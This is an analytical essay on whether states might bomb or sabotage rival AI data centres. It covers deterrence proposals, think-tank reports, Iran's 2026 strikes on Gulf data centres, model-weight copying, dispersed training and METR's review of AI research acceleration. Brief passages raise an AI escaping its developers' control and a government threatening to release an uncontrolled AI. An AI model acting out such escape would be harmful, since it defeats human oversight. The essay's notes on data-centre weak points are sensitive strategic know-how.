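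The ladder is meant to limit the danger, since a state can stop after a cyberattack if its rival heeds the warning. The "bloody nose" plan for North Korea had the same design and the same flaw, because the victim has to guess whether the first attack is a warning or the start of something larger. A mild cyberattack is easier to recognise as a warning than a bomb is, so the problem is probably smaller on the lower steps and just as serious near the top.

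Some critics would drop the threats altogether. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing them with "mutual restraint, assurance, and resilience". In a talk called *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall said that AGI might make preemptive war more tempting, but he called talk of bombing data centres "irresponsible rhetoric" that was spreading in the world's capitals.

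### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) covers the politics rather than the technology. It examines which variables push leaders towards a preventive war, how AGI would affect those variables, and what would follow in three scenarios.

Whether leaders would go to war over AI depends largely on how large a shift in power they expect. An AI that makes a rival's economy grow a little faster is no reason for war, but one that could disarm the rival's enemies might be. Import AI, a newsletter that covered the research, wrote that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Government advisers who warn leaders about AI could therefore make an attack more likely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a series of RAND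 exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would favour whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive American response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

Timing also matters, because there is time for diplomacy if the danger is ten years away but not if it is a month away. The effect of uncertainty is less obvious. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or near the danger is. Finally, an attacker has to judge whether the attack would work and what retaliation would follow, as Perry did over Yongbyon.

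Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and they kept that conclusion in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They base this judgement on scenarios rather than measured frequencies, but there are good reasons to think it is right. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and what it can do. It may also be strong enough to fear retaliation less. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack earlier, on weaker evidence, and against the country that is ahead.

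Past strikes on nuclear programmes fit this pattern. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, both times to protect a regional monopoly against a weaker state. MAIM relies mostly on the opposite case, in which a state that is behind threatens the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the more dangerous period may come just after one state succeeds, when it must decide whether to let anyone catch up.

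### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) cites a report in The Guardian that this was perhaps the first documented case of a state deliberately targeting commercial data centres to weaken an enemy's military and intelligence. Iran also published a list of further targets belonging to companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. It argued that such civilian-owned sites were legitimate targets because they were "functional extensions of adversarial power".

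The attacks show that a regional power can find and hit large data centres in countries with close American military ties. Commercial operators build data centres for efficiency, and most have no protection against military attack. They also rely on local power grids and equipment such as transformers and cooling systems, which can take months to replace, so an attacker may be able to disable one without hitting the chips. Dawn suggests that one successful strike could cripple AI services across a whole region for the length of a war. That would depend on how much work the operator could move to other sites.

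Iran's stated aim in attacking the Gulf data centres was to weaken the forces attacking it. It was not trying to stop anyone from developing a more powerful AI, and the data centres mainly supported services such as banking and healthcare. Iran was also already at war with the United States, whereas a government considering a preventive attack in peacetime would first have to ask whether the attack would start a war. The Gulf attacks are therefore decent evidence that a data centre is an easy target, but almost no evidence about whether losing one would stop an AI project, or how a nuclear power would respond if a rival bombed its most important data centre.

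### The rideout strategy

A few weeks later, RAND published a strategy that does not use preventive force. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give its adversaries. Frelinger and Mueller say this is not a plan for winning the race or for "restricting the pace of progress". Mueller was also one of the RAND critics of MAIM.

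In the decision rule's terms, MAIM is meant to stop the rival's programme, while the rideout strategy is meant to reduce H, the harm the programme would do. A country that expects to survive its rival's AGI has less reason to attack, and a country whose own AI industry could survive sabotage is a less attractive target. The two strategies conflict over protection. Under MAIM, states should avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because the balance depends on each side being able to hurt the other. Frelinger and Mueller, by contrast, regard resilience as a source of stability.

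Which of them is right depends on what AGI turns out to do. If the military advantage it brings is large but bearable, as most have been, the rideout strategy looks much safer. If it lets one state disarm all the others, preparing to ride it out may not be enough. Resilience against a foreign adversary would also do little about an AI that escapes its developers' control, the danger that worries MIRI most.

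### The CNAS report and the reaction to it

In August 2026 the idea reached the Washington foreign policy establishment. Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for the Center for a New American Security, a prominent think tank. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists. He then examines the choices Washington and Beijing would face while both were pursuing it, when one was close, when only one had it, and when both did.

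One of Stokes's nine recommendations is that officials rehearse "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. Another is to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The possible interventions include sabotage by infiltrators or cyberattack, and Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also considers airstrikes. "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", he writes (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). But he calls airstrikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on a French technology site. At an online event a week after publication, he said the Pentagon and the National Security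 Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

Headlines about the report focused mostly on the bombing, and the reaction was hostile in both the United States and China. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might or might not use them, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary, reported his remarks and accused Stokes of turning a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think tank does not make American policy but said such talk still poisons the atmosphere. In Shanghai, 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) carried a local AI researcher's response under a headline saying the United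 States was getting desperate. The OECD listed the proposal in a database of AI incidents and hazards as *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), although no strike had taken place.

Some of this criticism treats planning as if it were advocacy. Perry ordered a plan to bomb Yongbyon and then decided against using it, and a government that has never studied an option is more likely to misjudge it in a crisis. But a former official made this proposal in public, so unlike secret planning in the Pentagon, it gives Chinese officials a reason to disperse and protect their data centres before any American president has decided anything. It also came out while the two governments were setting up the channel for AI talks that their leaders had agreed on in May.

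Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for a strike. He doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which could sometimes prove unworkable. He also finds that AGI has so far mattered less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley. If both points are right, a strike would prevent a smaller and less certain harm than MAIM assumes, and it could start a war with a country whose nuclear missiles can already reach American cities. The kind of exercise he recommends would have to begin as Perry's planners did in 1994, by listing buildings and estimating how far the loss of each would set back the programme.

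## Whether an AI project can pass the point where force could stop it

Planners who wanted to bomb an AI project could start from a public list. The research group Epoch AI finds large data centres through company announcements, permits and satellite photographs, and estimates how much power their chips can draw. The estimates appear in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* and *Huawei Horinger*.

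| Site | Operator or main user | Power for chips, late 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic and Amazon | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 351 MW in 2028 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The estimates are rough, but about 80% should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The analysts concluded that one building at Horinger had started operating after they saw coloured smears from its spinning cooling fans in a satellite image and cars outside that had not been there before. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity.

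These sites meet the first condition for a strike, that the attacker can find the target and hit it, about as well as Yongbyon did in 1994. But North Korea's plutonium got out of reach in 2003 while the reactor was still standing. Four developments might similarly put an AI project beyond military prevention. The developer could copy its model out of the data centre, or spread its computing over many sites. AI could start to speed up its own development, or it could give a government military power that made an attack too dangerous. Few writers have compared these developments with North Korea's programme in any detail, so most of the parallels are inferences.

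### Copied weights

If a model's weights are one trillion numbers, called parameters, stored at two bytes each, the file is two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Sending it over a fast office internet connection, at ten gigabits a second, would take about 27 minutes. A trillion parameters is a realistic size. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reported training a model that large on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

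North Korea needed trucks to move its 50 tonnes of fuel, and American satellites photographed them. Someone could carry an AI model out of a building on a drive in a bag, and no satellite would see it. Hecker could also tell from the empty canisters left behind that the fuel had gone. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an attacker could not tell from what remained whether anyone had made copies, or how many.

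The comparison with plutonium starts to fail here, because weights do nothing without compute (specialised chips and the processing they supply). Analysts usually measure compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding a two-terabyte model in memory takes 25 H100s, so in practice an operator might use four servers with eight chips each. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity, those 32 chips would draw about 70 kilowatts. Epoch AI mostly looks for sites that will draw at least 100 megawatts, more than a thousand times as much. A state could therefore run a few copies of its model almost anywhere without outsiders noticing.

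It could not train a better model that way. Going by the figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the largest training run up to 2025, which produced Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If the chips work in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% of their top speed, the 32 chips would need more than 800 years to repeat that run. Horinger would need about four months, and Colossus 2 a little over a week.

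Copying the weights thus puts the version copied permanently out of an attacker's reach. If that model can already help its users design a pathogen, the copy preserves most of the danger, but an attacker who fears a later model that nobody has trained yet can still try to destroy the chips needed to train it. When a developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have done, anyone can download them, and no attack on any country will remove them from circulation.

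### Dispersed compute

Developers can also spread the chips across different locations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In distributed training, one developer coordinates many sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many independent contributors pool their machines.

Epoch AI analysed an extreme case of the first kind, a ten-gigawatt training run split among 23 American sites connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each site would process its share of a batch of data and calculate how the weights should change. The sites would then exchange results, update their copies of the model and start the next batch. A batch would take about five seconds and the exchange less than a quarter of a second, so the whole run would take at most 5% longer than on one campus. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building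 the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large campuses while they can find enough power for them, because a single site is simpler to run.

Spreading ten gigawatts over 23 sites would give an attacker more targets but would not hide them. Each site would draw about 435 MW, more than twice what Horinger draws now and still too much to put underground easily. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists hardening and concealment among the ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. Both methods seem much more practical for a few servers running a finished model than for a site training the next one.

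An attacker would already have many targets to hit. Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites, which together hold about 44% of the world's AI compute. Destroying all of them would leave more than half untouched, much of it probably in smaller buildings. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest single site at less than 2% of the total. Public data is also sparse on China, where an American planner would most want it. Only three of the 86 sites are Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Governments presumably know of more sites through satellites and spies.

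Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than its location. Five American companies held 71% of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears of untraceable training overstated, because only about a dozen companies own enough capacity for the most advanced models, even with all their sites combined. This helps a government that wants to regulate companies on its own territory, but it helps a foreign air force much less, because the air force would still have to hit each site separately.

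Decentralised training would be harder to stop, but at the end of 2025 the largest models that volunteers and small companies had trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models. The compute used for decentralised training was growing about twenty-fold a year, compared with five-fold at the frontier, so it would catch up in about five and a half years if those trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that it will catch up this decade, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

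In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly think that AI projects are probably easy to watch and sabotage as long as advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change.

How well dispersal protects an AI developer's compute depends on how many chips survive an attack. A developer that loses 95% of its chips has only a twentieth of its compute left and will fall behind. By contrast, an attack that destroyed 95% of North Korea's arsenal could still be a disaster, because one surviving bomb might kill 100,000 people. Similarly, one surviving copy of a model's weights is as useful to the developer as a thousand.

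### How long the damage would last

The second condition is that the damage lasts. North Korea can still use the plutonium it separated in 2003, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A stored model doesn't degrade either, but other developers catch up with it. Epoch AI estimates that a volunteer network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak, which simulated proteins on people's spare computers, could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023. If a state saved only its model's weights from an attack, they would probably lose most of their military and commercial value within a few years, although a model that could help someone make a pathogen would remain just as capable of doing so.

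Chips can be replaced, but doing so is expensive. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Horinger so far at $6.4 billion and the full cost of Colossus 2 at $58 billion. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, whereas North Korea took about six years to build its small reactor.

The growth rate of computing capacity gives a rough estimate of how long a strike would delay an AI project. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a project's total compute grew at the same rate, and new chips kept arriving after the attack, destroying three quarters of its compute would set it back two doublings, or 14 months. Destroying 90% would set it back about 23 months. By comparison, Ashton Carter expected the bombing of Yongbyon to gain "many years".

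The delay would be longer in China, which is short of chips. Huawei's main difficulty is getting enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million imported Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. China might therefore need several years to recover from a strike that destroyed a large stock of imported chips, provided the United States also stopped selling replacements.

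Domestic chips weaken that second step. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips but will train on Chinese ones, at extra cost, when they have to. As that cost falls, an embargo will do less to prolong the effects of an attack. The chip factories would then become the more important target, and attacking them would be much more provocative.

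Know-how would survive almost any attack. Iraq's engineers went on to a larger programme after Israel bombed their reactor. AI researchers could rebuild more easily, because their code is as portable as the weights and much of the underlying research is public. Mark Beall's *DoD & AGI Preparedness* includes the assassination of leading researchers among the threats that the United States should prepare for, but even assassinations would probably delay a large project rather than stop it.

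### Retaliation and consent

The two countries with the most advanced AI projects have long had nuclear weapons, the United States since 1945 and China since 1964, so none of this decides whether an open attack on them is possible. In the decision rule q × H > r × W, the cost of war, W, was enormous for an attack on either country before anyone had built a large AI data centre. Both countries' AI projects therefore started beyond the point of no return, at least for attacks with bombs and missiles.

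AI could in principle reverse this by making nuclear retaliation impossible, but James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it will not. A state planning to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival could never test the whole attack. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. He concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

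Covert sabotage is still possible, because a government that cannot prove who ruined a training run has less reason to start a war over it. A leader who took the risk of human extinction as seriously as Yudkowsky does might also accept even a nuclear war to prevent extinction, though no government has said it thinks this way.

The point past which force could no longer stop an AI project would therefore matter mostly for weaker states. A country without nuclear weapons that built its own advanced AI might be open to attack early on and safe later, as North Korea was thought to be. But such a country would almost certainly depend on foreign chips, and the United States could cut off the supply long before it considered bombing. The United States would be tempted to use force mainly if the country had already stockpiled chips or stolen a strong model.

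Consent for an attack would be even more complicated than in Korea. If the United States attacked a data centre in China, China could retaliate against Taiwan, Japan or South Korea before striking America. A data centre in a small country may also belong to a company from a large one, as the sites that Iran hit in the Gulf did, so an attacker would have to consider both governments.

### AI as its own deterrent

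North Korea's artillery deterred attack at first, and its nuclear weapons did so later. A weaker state might hope that its AI would also deter attack, for example by finding ways to shut down an attacker's power grid.

An AI deterrent would have to meet requirements much like those Hecker gave his North Korean hosts: the state must have the capability, convince its enemies that it does, and still be able to use it after being attacked. Copies of the model's weights and a few hidden servers might meet the last requirement. Convincing the enemy looks harder. North Korea could fly a missile over the sea without making the next one easier to stop, but a state that demonstrates a cyberattack shows its enemies which flaw to repair. If it keeps the cyberattack secret, they have no particular reason to fear it.

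Biological weapons would be a more straightforward deterrent. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects AI to make them much easier to develop. Fearon sees the spread of weapons of mass destruction to small groups as a larger danger than war between great powers. If AI helped a state make a biological weapon, though, the weapon itself would deter attack. The state would no longer need the data centre as a deterrent, and bombing it would be too late to prevent the weapon's development.

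Beall also mentions that a government might threaten to release an AI that nobody controls, which he calls the "ultimate doomsday device". This threat has the same weakness as North Korea's law on automatic launch, because carrying it out would endanger the country that made it. The AI could also do serious harm only if it found enough compute on other people's machines. A desperate government might still make the threat, and its enemies could hardly be certain that it was bluffing.

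### Nothing like a seismic signal

Seismic stations picked up North Korea's first nuclear test within minutes. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, British and American aircraft caught radioactive dust in paper filters. According to an article for the Modern War Institute, there will probably be no comparable evidence of superintelligence. The article adds that some senior Americans refused to believe the 1949 evidence until other intelligence supported it. Recognising a superintelligent AI would probably take even longer, it says, particularly if the AI does not resemble human intelligence.

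There may not even be an event to detect. In the CNAS report, Stokes warns that the phases of rivalry it describes may blur together if the emergence of AGI is "neither discrete nor observable". A nuclear test is a discrete, observable event, but two well-informed analysts could look at the same AI model and disagree about whether it counts as AGI.

Anyone with satellite photographs can see when the cooling fans at Horinger start turning, but the heat they expel reveals no more about the work inside than heat did at Kangson. Epoch AI points out that one data centre can run many jobs for many customers. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, asks whether AI will make important scientific discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing for an outsider to observe. If it does, the building would look the same before and after a military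 breakthrough.

### AI that speeds up its own development

In November 2026 there was an unusually well-documented test of whether anyone can tell when a project has passed a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy that sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether this was happening. Its researchers reviewed internal data on computing, staffing, and released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

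METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, as Lorica summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

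Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that these statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes the date even less clear, because the reviewers thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already met the threshold, though they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

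So people with access to the company's private data could not date the crossing of the threshold to within several months, or be sure that it had happened. A foreign intelligence service would find this much harder. A government that had promised to attack when the threshold was crossed would have had to choose between July, before any announcement, and November, when the announcement was a forecast.

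Crossing this threshold also does not put a project beyond the reach of force, because an AI that helps with research still needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. Acceleration seems to matter more because it increases the progress lost during a delay. If progress doubles in speed, a strike that delays a project by 14 months takes away what used to be 28 months of progress. That could make an attack more attractive to a worried rival, while leaving the rival less time to think. Force would become less effective if AI also made training more efficient, rather than just speeding up research, because a project that could train strong models with far fewer chips could do more with the hardware that survived a strike.

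### A military advantage built by AI

The closest parallel to North Korea's bomb would be an AI that gave its owner weapons or defences good enough to deter any attack. Pruet and colleagues give an example of how quickly this might happen. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress at the old pace by 2040. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its planned Columbia-class missile submarines, which depend on being hard to find.

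Many specialists doubt that an advantage like this would be decisive. The Modern War Institute article argues that AI will help people find weapons but also hide them, for instance by running fleets of underwater drones that imitate a submarine. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a decisive advantage requires reducing the harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would be possible only if many demanding technical conditions were all met.

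A smaller advantage could still protect a weaker state if it let the state shoot down enough aircraft or threaten enough damage to make a strike not worthwhile, even without disarming the attacker. Of the four candidate thresholds, only this one would rule out force the way North Korea's arsenal did, by raising W. It also requires work outside the data centre. Someone has to build the interceptors or drones, and satellites can see factories and test flights. An attacker might therefore get more warning of this threshold than of the other three.

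### The belief that a window is closing

Beall makes the most forceful case for a deadline. In May 2025 he told an audience of technologists and officials that they had perhaps 1,000 days, or until early 2028, before they stood "at the bank of the Rubicon". Once AGI emerges, he said, events will move beyond anyone's control. He called for stronger deterrence, research on controlling AI and a bargain with China, not an attack. Barnett and Scher also want governments to act early, by building MIRI's "off switch" before they need it. Their argument for haste is persuasive even without a sharp threshold, because chip monitoring takes years to set up and gets harder as the chips spread.

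The evidence on copying, dispersal and acceleration fits a gradual loss of leverage better than a single deadline. A copied model is beyond recall within half an hour, but its owner still needs large buildings to improve it. Dispersal makes an attack more expensive with each new site. Pruet and colleagues argue that this difference matters for peace because a state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but has a much stronger reason to attack first if they are abrupt and decisive. They add that a government which believes it has time to respond is less likely to act pre-emptively.

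That makes the belief dangerous whether or not it is correct. Suppose a leader sees a 20% chance that a rival's AI project is a serious threat, one that would do the country 200 units of harm. A strike would remove the threat but do an expected 30 units of harm itself. If the leader must strike today or never, striking looks better, because doing nothing has an expected harm of 40. But if the leader can wait a year, learn the truth and strike only if the threat is real, the expected harm falls to 6. Even if the option to strike might disappear during that year, waiting is better until the chance of losing it reaches about 70%. The rival's project is the same in all these cases, and a leader who strikes at once has an 80% chance of attacking a harmless one.

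Leaders have been wrong about when the chance to use force would end, as Barak was about Iran, but the chance to bury North Korea's fuel did end in 2003. An adviser who says that time is running out may be right, and the leader will usually have no good way to check.

Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do, and Patell and Guest agree. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI. Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on rivals staying open with each other while they race, which seems unlikely.

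Moving an AI project's chips into tunnels or spreading them over more sites makes a later attack less likely to succeed, which gives a frightened rival a reason to attack sooner. Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure rivals instead, by making it harmful to its own interests or technically difficult to use AI to threaten another country's survival. They admit that a promise made today may not bind a later government with far more power. But rivals will probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one and whether it would use it to destroy them, so even partial reassurance might persuade them to wait.
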